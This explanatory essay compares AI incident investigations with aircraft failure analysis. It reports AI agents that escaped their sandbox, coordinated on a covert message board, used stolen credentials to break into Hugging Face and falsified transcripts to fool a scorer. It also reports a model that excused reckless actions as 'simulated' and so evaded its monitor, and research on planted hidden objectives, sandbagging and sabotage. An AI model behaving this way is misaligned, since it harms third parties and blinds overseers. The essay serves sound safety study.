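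The researchers then checked whether reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning, which should have made the behaviour more common as training went on. For Mythos 5, the share of attempts flagged for it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic took this as a sign that training did not directly encourage the behaviour. However, the flagged examples were mild, such as arguing that a shortcut obeyed the letter of the rules, and the company doesn't know how they relate to the severe bias in the incident.

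In a rarer pattern that more closely resembled the incident, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or application was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of training attempts, mainly in tasks that involved using a computer screen, some of which had faults that ruled out the intended solution. The model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain why the bias is toward assuming a simulation, but this pattern also became less common during Mythos 5's training.

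The closest Anthropic came to a controlled experiment was a test of a possible remedy. It has tasks that train a model to accept failure when there is no legitimate solution. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early examples of these tasks and another without them, and released the second because employees found it more usable. During the inquiry, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger set of these tasks. The average bias scores were about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the retrained version.

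Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The experiment supports this, although it used more of these tasks than were available at the time. The experiment can't show where the bias came from, because the checkpoint was already more biased than the finished model. The bias must have come from earlier in training or from something common to many Claude models.

Flawed training tasks are another possible cause. A review that began in April had flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems that included rewarding models for cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did so. Like the Comet tank test, this result makes a suspected cause believable but doesn't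 show that it operated in the original case, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

### Who can check the inquiry

Automated reviewers can repeat the mistake that Anthropic made in July. When the company ran its existing monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour over the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. An investigator might likewise do better to read the actions before the explanation.

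Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs it counted, and staff could not check them all by hand. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the 90% and 40% figures for the scope reminder, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both. It acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Outsiders can examine the model's reasoning and actions in the published Mythos 5 transcript, but they need access to the model to repeat the resampling.

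Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic have appeared since the agreement, and they show how much the terms of access matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

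## How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in

METR investigated in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and read raw transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought. But they could not run the model behind most of the attack, and some of the transcripts contained false entries. They spent much of their effort finding out how complete and accurate the records were.

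### What the agents did

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skills. In each task, a model receives a known software flaw and must use it to capture a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. Some agents reached the internet, found login credentials that people had exposed there, and used them against Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Hugging Face disclosed the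 break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

Many agents had a task that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the targets. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

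(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. But agents that could not solve their task probably also ran for longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out what their flags should be. They did not simply submit them, because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

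### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made three visits to OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for one two-day visit, but they spent six days there and spoke to nine of the company's researchers.

The outside investigators had two main sources of evidence. One was a copy of the main message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. They put the fragments together and recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

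OpenAI did not provide all of this at the start. On the first visit it supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method favours runs in which something dramatic happened and can leave out the agents that planned or assisted, so the investigators needed to know how much was missing.

### Matching messages to their writers

Names alone could not identify who wrote the messages, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. But an agent's transcript should contain the action that posted each of its messages. If investigators choose messages at random and look for these actions in the transcripts, the share they find is an estimate of how complete the transcripts are.

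The investigators and OpenAI ran this check several times:

| Transcripts searched | Messages checked | Writer found |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, by the investigators | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| About 285, by OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| About 285, by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
| About 1,300, by the investigators | 100 on any subject | About 99% |

Finding 3 writers in a sample of only 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed that range considerably, and after allowing for writers the search had missed, the company estimated the share at roughly 30%. The early drafts of the investigators' report were therefore based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

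For the last visit, OpenAI provided every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the main message board, so nobody had to judge which runs were important. From this larger set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that was assigning work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it was a stage in a project.

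In the final check, an AI analyst searched all the transcripts for the writers of 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them. For about six more it found the agent or script that had probably written the message, but not the moment of writing. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so at least one of the counts is slightly off.)

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. If the true figure were only 95%, the chance of failing to find the writer of at most one message in 100 would be

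0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

The sample therefore supports "over 95%" fairly well, but "well over" is a best estimate. The transcripts were less complete than the list of agents. The search found the exact action for only 93 messages, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The check's sample came from the main board, so it did not cover messages that agents sent through other parts of the same service or, sometimes, through outside websites. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the service, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not examine carefully.

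### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. The investigators needed the missing times to work out which agent had an idea first and which others had copied it.

They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. For the actions between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If the known times are t₁ and t₂, with n steps between them, the estimated time of step k is

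t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × k/n

Suppose an agent sees the time as 14:00 and, 20 steps later, as 14:10. Spacing the steps evenly puts the fifth at 14:02:30. This estimate will be wrong if one of the steps was a long wait.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, half the errors were under about 12 seconds, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers places where estimation is easy. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

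The estimated times are accurate enough to show the attack growing from hour to hour, but not always to show which agent acted first. Three agents seem to have made false entries in their transcripts before the agent whose method spread across the board. Either the other agents did not notice these earlier successes, or the estimated times are wrong.

### Missing and false entries

Some gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's computer to an earlier state. A reset also removed the recent part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it saw messages it did not remember sending. The investigators estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity from after the agents found the board. Other gaps came from transcripts that stopped too early.

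The evidence from before the attack has a much larger gap. The period under investigation officially began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that day OpenAI replaced the package service, which erased the message board that agents had been using. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so the messages may still exist.

False entries are a different problem, because a transcript that contains them can look complete. In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, some entries did not match what the agent's computer had done. The agents had falsified these entries deliberately, hoping to convince an imagined scorer that they had captured their flags in the intended way. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of falsification. If agents had gone on to more ambitious falsification, the investigators would have expected to find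 some intermediate cases too, but they could not rule it out.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because an early search for deception missed the false entries and a later one overlooked some that the investigators already knew about. The chain of thought helped because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. After Anthropic's incidents, the actions had been more reliable than the model's explanations, but at OpenAI the reasoning could show that a recorded action was false.

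The message board might have been altered as well. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system it ran on. The investigators found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages before then, but they found no attempt that succeeded. They did not have the transcripts from 19 July.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not explain why. They suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but did not know what. Because these agents stopped, the investigators also could not say how they would have tried to pass the test.

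### Analysts from the same model family

A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 170 hours to read one transcript of three million tokens, and about a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

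The analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and selected passages for the investigators to read. One search looked for agents that had thought of warning a human about the attack. It returned ten examples, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents had given a warning.

With so few results, people could check each one, but they could not do this for most of the work because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

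The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analyst replied that the first might have been too severe, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

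Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying, but thought they could have missed one. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect them. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, since that model might have made different mistakes. Findings that people could verify directly, such as the existence of particular messages, are therefore stronger than those that depend on thousands of the analysts' judgements.

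### What OpenAI found in the training runs

The investigators' remit did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI studied that question by reviewing the reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past attempts in training and evaluation, and it published its report on the same day as theirs.

OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. Agents usually cheated by looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a program. In one run, agents also increasingly explored parts of their computer systems unrelated to the task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

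Some examples show how training could have encouraged this. One task required an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer running the site and changed the time there. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. Both agents received high scores in training.

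The message board also had precedents. In May, an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the service and began leaving their own notes. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together using an official tool, and believes they extended the habit to situations where the tool was switched off. The research model trained while the unofficial board was available.

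These examples are better evidence than the rising rates. A model that becomes more capable will find more loopholes whether or not its training rewards them, so a rise alone can't show that the rewards were responsible. Still, such rewards would be expected to produce this trend. Anthropic's comparable search had found the opposite trend, with biased reasoning becoming less common during Mythos 5's training.

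### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI says the agents that broke into Hugging Face "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators' figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the AI analysts, 97 of them sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought a solution or a record of other agents' attempts. By these labels, at least 86 sought both. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely and considered the two motives hard to separate.

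There is a good argument for their reading. Many agents already had their flag and were convinced that their task had no proper solution, so a stolen answer would have been little use to them. However, agents also downloaded private files from CyberGym, a closely related test. Those files might contain solutions, but they might also show how a scorer judged earlier attempts.

Resampling could have helped settle this. The investigators could have restarted agents from just before they joined the attack, with an added line saying that the scorer checked only the flag. An agent that was trying to fool the scorer should then have submitted its flag and stopped.

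The reports also conflict about which records the agents altered. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but the investigators guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI has a separate, unaltered log, comparing it with the transcripts would be the simplest way to find every false entry.

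The investigators could not address the conflict in their report because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had read and commented on several drafts of the investigators' report.

### The terms of access

The resampling experiment was impossible because OpenAI had withdrawn access to the research model. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July and later described it as deactivated, encrypted and off limits to researchers. It told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. The precaution was understandable because the model had just broken out of its test environment, but it prevented anyone from testing an explanation on the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, even though its weights still existed. A controlled copy with no outside connections might have allowed such tests while keeping the model contained, although reproducing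 the attack would also have required a simulated message board and many other agents.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. It found that the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI called these results preliminary and did not say which model it had tested.

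The agreed scope also prevented the investigators from considering whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had responded. Nor could they look into the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. These limits matter because OpenAI's security staff had noticed unusual activity on 27 June and traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, but had decided not to stop the test.

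OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model had been trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

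Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, controlled the data and edited the result, and it would decide whether to invite the same people again. The NTSB, by contrast, kept the wreckage of Flight 800 in its own investigators' hangar.

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and wrote that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but said they stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions". Readers can't tell which passages those judgement calls affected. But OpenAI had also responded to criticism of its evidence by twice inviting the investigators back and providing the transcripts that exposed the gaps in their earlier drafts.

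In July, before the work at OpenAI began, METR described what it considers a full inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and suggested that shorter inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. In the August investigation, the investigators had interviews and most of the transcripts, but OpenAI searched the training runs itself.

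For the most thorough inquiries, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting model's behaviour changes. Researchers could train a model without the tasks that had rewarded agents for sharing data through improvised channels. If the model still used a message board when it found one, those tasks were not necessary for the behaviour. This would help separate the effect of the rewards from that of growing ability, which is not possible from OpenAI's trends.

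METR also wants investigators to examine whether a company's planned remedies would work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders could check this by running the monitor on the July transcripts, but an incident the monitor's designers had not studied would be a fairer test.

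## How investigators are tested on failures with known causes

After a real failure, nobody can look up the right answer. The NTSB could compare its striation count for the Flight 232 disk with the number of flights, but no record showed when the crack began. Researchers need failures with known causes to measure how often a method gives the right answer, so metallurgists break specimens under recorded loads, and AI researchers train a flaw into a model and ask someone else to find it.

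### Striation counts on test specimens

A testing machine records exactly how many load cycles it applies, so an analyst can check a count of the striations on the broken specimen against that record. Hershko, Mandelker and colleagues (2008), in *Assessment of fatigue striation counting accuracy using high resolution scanning electron microscope*, did this with two aluminium and two steel specimens. They found that counting can be highly accurate, but they also met several difficulties and wrote guidelines for avoiding them. Four specimens are too few to show how often analysts miscount in ordinary work.

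In *Counting on Fatigue*, DeVries, Ruth and Dennies of Boeing compared two ways of estimating when a crack had started in a titanium part on a test rig. One was to subtract the striation count from the total number of cycles applied. The other was acoustic emission, which picks up the sound of metal cracking. The two estimates differed by between 0.6% and 22%, and the researchers considered variations of up to 20% reasonable for striation counting. Since the acoustic method can also be wrong, this range is not the error of the striation count itself.

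A miscount also matters more the earlier the crack began. Suppose a part breaks after 20,000 cycles and the analyst counts 20% too many striations. If the crack grew for the last 5,000 cycles, the analyst will put its start at cycle 14,000 instead of 15,000, which is 7% too early. If it grew for the last 15,000, the estimate will be cycle 2,000 instead of 5,000, which is 60% too early. For the Flight 232 disk, a 20% error in the count would be about 3,100 flights.

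Some of the error comes from measuring the crack's path. In *Quantitative Assessment of Fatigue Crack Growth Path on Propagation Cycle Estimation*, Bowry, Glover and colleagues studied titanium engine parts broken on a rig, including one with a 24-millimetre crack that turned a corner. Measuring that crack with a straight line from the origin underestimated its length by 23%, but adding up several short lines reduced the error to 2.5%. The striations were about twice as dense on the inside of the corner as on the outside, so measuring along a different route changed the estimated number of cycles by 4 to 15%. They compared these estimates with each other, not with the number of cycles the rig had applied.

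Measuring striations is still laborious. *A Software-Aided Approach to Increase Accuracy and Efficiency of Fractographic Image Analysis* (Macha, 2025) calls the current method prone to error and describes software that partly automates it.

### Putting dates on a fracture surface

Engineers can make a test crack easier to read by changing the loads at known times, so that each change leaves a recognisable band. Barter and Wanhill (2008), in *Marker loads for quantitative fractography of fatigue cracks in aerospace alloys*, review ways of doing this. If one band lies at depth a₁ and formed after N₁ cycles, and the next lies at a₂ and formed after N₂, the crack's average growth per cycle between them was

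(a₂ − a₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

This gives an independent check on the striations. Suppose two bands are 0.5 millimetres apart and the machine applied 1,000 cycles between them, so the crack grew an average of 0.5 micrometres per cycle. If the striations there are 0.6 micrometres apart, an analyst will count only about 830 of them, 17% too few. Barter and Wanhill warn that the spacing of very fine striations in particular may not match the crack's overall growth rate.

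The bands must be visible, but making them must not change how the crack grows. An extra load more than about 20% above the others leaves a clear mark but can slow the crack for some time. In one series of tests, engineers instead grouped small loads already in the sequence and applied them just before the highest load. Groups of 427 or 1,177 cycles left good bands only once the crack was longer than about a millimetre, while a group of 2,204 left them at every length.

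Tests with known loads can show how an analyst might misread a fracture surface. In another test, each simulated flight included two large increases in load. Only one reached the peak load, but both left similar giant striations, so an analyst who did not know the sequence could have counted every flight twice. The Flight 232 count had the same ambiguity, and the part was made of a titanium alloy, which made it harder to read. Aluminium alloys usually show striations well, but titanium alloys and strong steels may not.

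### A model with a secret objective

The AI version of this test is called an auditing game. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its model was trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, to get higher scores.

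Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model using Llama, a family of models with public weights. Like Marks and colleagues, they trained it in three stages:

1. The model read artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a fondness for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. It learned to give answers that exploited these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model came to exploit those as well, so it had learned more than a list of habits.
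3. It learned to resist questions about its objective. According to the documents, reward models gave extremely low scores to answers that admitted flaws in training, so keeping the secret also served the objective.

An auditor of such a model has to find both the odd habits visible in its answers and the reason for them, which the answers don't show.

Three of the four human teams that investigated the original model detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

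Two of the methods that worked on the original model almost always failed on the copy once the third stage of training was complete. Marks and colleagues had got the original to reveal information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts by making it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% by making it continue a description of "the assistant".

The researchers got better results with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations down into features. They found a feature that was active both when the copy exploited a bias and when it read the documents from the first stage. But the same feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers, who already knew the objective, were unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not.

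### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can start a language model afresh as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated investigator found the Marks model's objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

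Four independent attempts would be enough for that, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is about 43%. Many investigators should therefore have done better, unless they shared blind spots or the pooling step missed correct answers. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

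AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 altered versions of Llama. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess, with one of two methods. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was correct.

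| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus a second model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Plus a second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Plus a second model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Plus a change to the activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Trying to make models honest hurt the investigation because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

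Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key seems to conflict with this result, but it came from a single model, and the investigator could search the training data, which none of the AuditBench tools did. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

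### Finding the behaviour but not the cause

Investigators sometimes had the right evidence but did not understand it. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly but mistook it for flattery.

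Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer tool in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one small add-on that made each copy report its own behaviour when asked. They could then attach the add-on to an altered copy that it had never been trained on. With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but compared with the 58.0% in the table, the lead would be only about one percentage point.

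With the add-on, the copy of the Marks model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours across 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. It never reported trying to raise its reward model scores, so an investigator would have had a good list of symptoms but no explanation for them. The researchers had trained the add-on using models with one main behaviour each, which may be why the copy did not report what the 52 behaviours had in common.

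The result was similar for nine models that had learned to obey harmful requests written in cipher. The add-on and the software that summarised its reports identified, in 57.8% of attempts, that the models were willing to comply, but the add-on did not mention the cipher.

Most of these scores don't measure whether investigators can identify causes in training. On AuditBench, a model that learned flattery from documents and one that learned it from conversations have the same correct answer. Because the researchers know how they trained each model, they could also ask investigators to work that out. In the illustrative case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a model's provider traces harmful behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. A regulator without access to the model has low confidence, because it can show that the behaviour is systematic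 but not whether it comes from the model or from its input. These ratings are judgements, and a blind test of this kind could measure how often a "high confidence" finding is right.

### Telling flawed models from sound ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators would wrongly judge a sound model to be flawed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. Auditors were given five models and had to pick out those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Some of the models had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors. At first the auditors classified one model correctly, and judged all three sound models to be sandbagging. They classified two correctly after they were allowed to retrain the models. Tossing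 a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Auditors did much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two they had not trained to sabotage it. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 tries.

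The researcher worked from about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had held with the models. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, and its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The game was fairly easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

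### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that flaws from ordinary training may be different or harder to find, a limitation Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge for AuditBench. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a flaw that emerged by accident might be more diffuse.

Two results support the objection. The most successful AuditBench tool made models continue passages of text, and it worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time on one group of them. These models had been trained on descriptions of their own flaws, whereas nobody had written documents about ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins before it developed. Shenoy and colleagues found that the add-on reported a behaviour in 8 to 10% of answers when the behaviour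 was already present in the starting model, compared with 22 to 26% when they had planted it afterwards.

But planted flaws could also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, so its chain of thought contains no sign of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, wrote openly about falsifying their records. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also see itself as sandbagging, which could make some methods more effective, although *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an online post about the same study, allows that it might not. Success rates on planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than on real ones.

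Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues defend their test by arguing that their model is realistic, because real models do exploit the biases of their reward models, as GPT-4o's flattery suggests. That shows that the behaviour is realistic, but not that training on artificial documents produces it in the same way as reinforcement learning. AuditBench uses models trained in several different ways, since a tool that works across them is more likely to work on the next model. So far, few tools have worked across that range.

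Anthropic has also used its automated auditors on real models. In Claude 4, the auditors found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state. This is good evidence that they are useful outside auditing games, but it can't show what they missed.

Researchers can also get a known answer without planting a fault. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they tested activation-reading tools, establishing causes by editing prompts. For causes in training, researchers could start with an accidental fault, such as the Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and confirm its cause by retraining. They could then give the original model to investigators who had not been told the cause.

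## What the cases share and where they differ

Tests on failures with known causes are most useful when their results also apply to later failures. Results for metals usually do, because cracks in similar alloys grow by the same physics, but a finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor. AI investigations have some clear advantages over fractography, but this is their main weakness.

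### Who makes the record

The crack in the fan disk from Flight 232 left marks even though nobody designed the disk to record each flight. An AI transcript, by contrast, exists only if someone's software saves it, and resets at OpenAI erased parts of some transcripts.

Even so, the NTSB could check its striation count only because the airline had recorded the disk's take-offs and landings. A model also carries one record that nobody has to plan, since every step of training changes its weights. That record is much harder to read than a fatigue crack, which preserves its history in order from the origin outwards. Training changes the same weights again and again, so their final values don't show what happened first. Checkpoints partly solve this problem by tying a known state to a known time, as changes of load do when they leave bands on a test crack.

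Examination can use up a fracture surface but not a model's weights, so the usual obstacle for AI investigators is getting permission to examine them. The outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face break-in could not run the model behind most of the attack, although its weights still existed.

### What a re-run proves

The Comet tank test gave only one result, from an aircraft other than those that crashed, so it could not show how much fatigue life varied between Comet cabins. Anthropic could restart the same model from the same point many times. One model had decided to stop attacking, which looked encouraging, but it rarely made that decision again when restarted. Anthropic could also change one thing at a time to see which changes stopped an attack.

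AI investigators are well ahead on this point, but a model may detect that a re-run is a test and behave better as a result. The Comet investigators did not face this problem when they tested the cabin in a water tank.

### Evidence that the suspect can change

Fire, sea water and rubbing damage fracture surfaces regardless of what investigators hope to find, and burn damage is usually visible. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified transcripts specifically to mislead the people or systems reading them, and false entries can look genuine.

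People can mislead aircraft investigators too. Four companies had an interest in where Flight 232's titanium came from, so the NTSB hid the identities of the samples it sent them. AI developers can take a comparable precaution by storing a second log where the agent cannot reach it. Unlike a broken disk, an AI model can explain its own conduct, and Anthropic at first believed too much of the explanation Mythos 5 gave.

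### How far back the trail leads

| Case | Earliest cause with good evidence | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 232 | A defect that formed while the titanium was molten | Which ingot the disk came from |
| Comet G-ALYP | Fatigue in a highly stressed part of the cabin | Whether a manufacturing flaw started the crack |
| Flight 800 | Hot, flammable vapour in the centre fuel tank | What ignited it |
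| Claude's false answer about Karpathy | Features for a familiar name that suppressed the default reply | Which training examples set that balance |
| ChatGPT's goblins | A reward meant for one personality | Why the reward favoured goblins |
| Claude's attacks | Biased reasoning and recklessness, along with faults in the tests | What in training produced them |
| Hugging Face break-in | Impossible tasks, and probably rewards for similar shortcuts | Whether the agents would have attacked without those rewards |

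Investigators traced the cause furthest back in the Flight 232 case, largely because the defect itself showed at which stage of manufacture it had formed. A model's behaviour rarely shows which stage of training produced it. A flattering answer looks the same whether the habit came from pre-training, from imitating examples or from reinforcement learning. OpenAI avoided this problem in the goblin case because it could search for the word at every stage.

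AI investigators could in principle go further than metallurgists by retraining the model without the suspected cause. None of these investigations did so, probably because retraining is expensive.

### Does a mark keep its meaning?

Fractography is not always as exact as the striation count from Flight 232. In *The Failure Analysts’ Mightiest Tool* (2018), Neidel, Cagliyan and colleagues, who investigate broken machine parts at Siemens, describe reading fracture surfaces as an art and "certainly not a science". They note that tool steel broken by overload can have no readable features.

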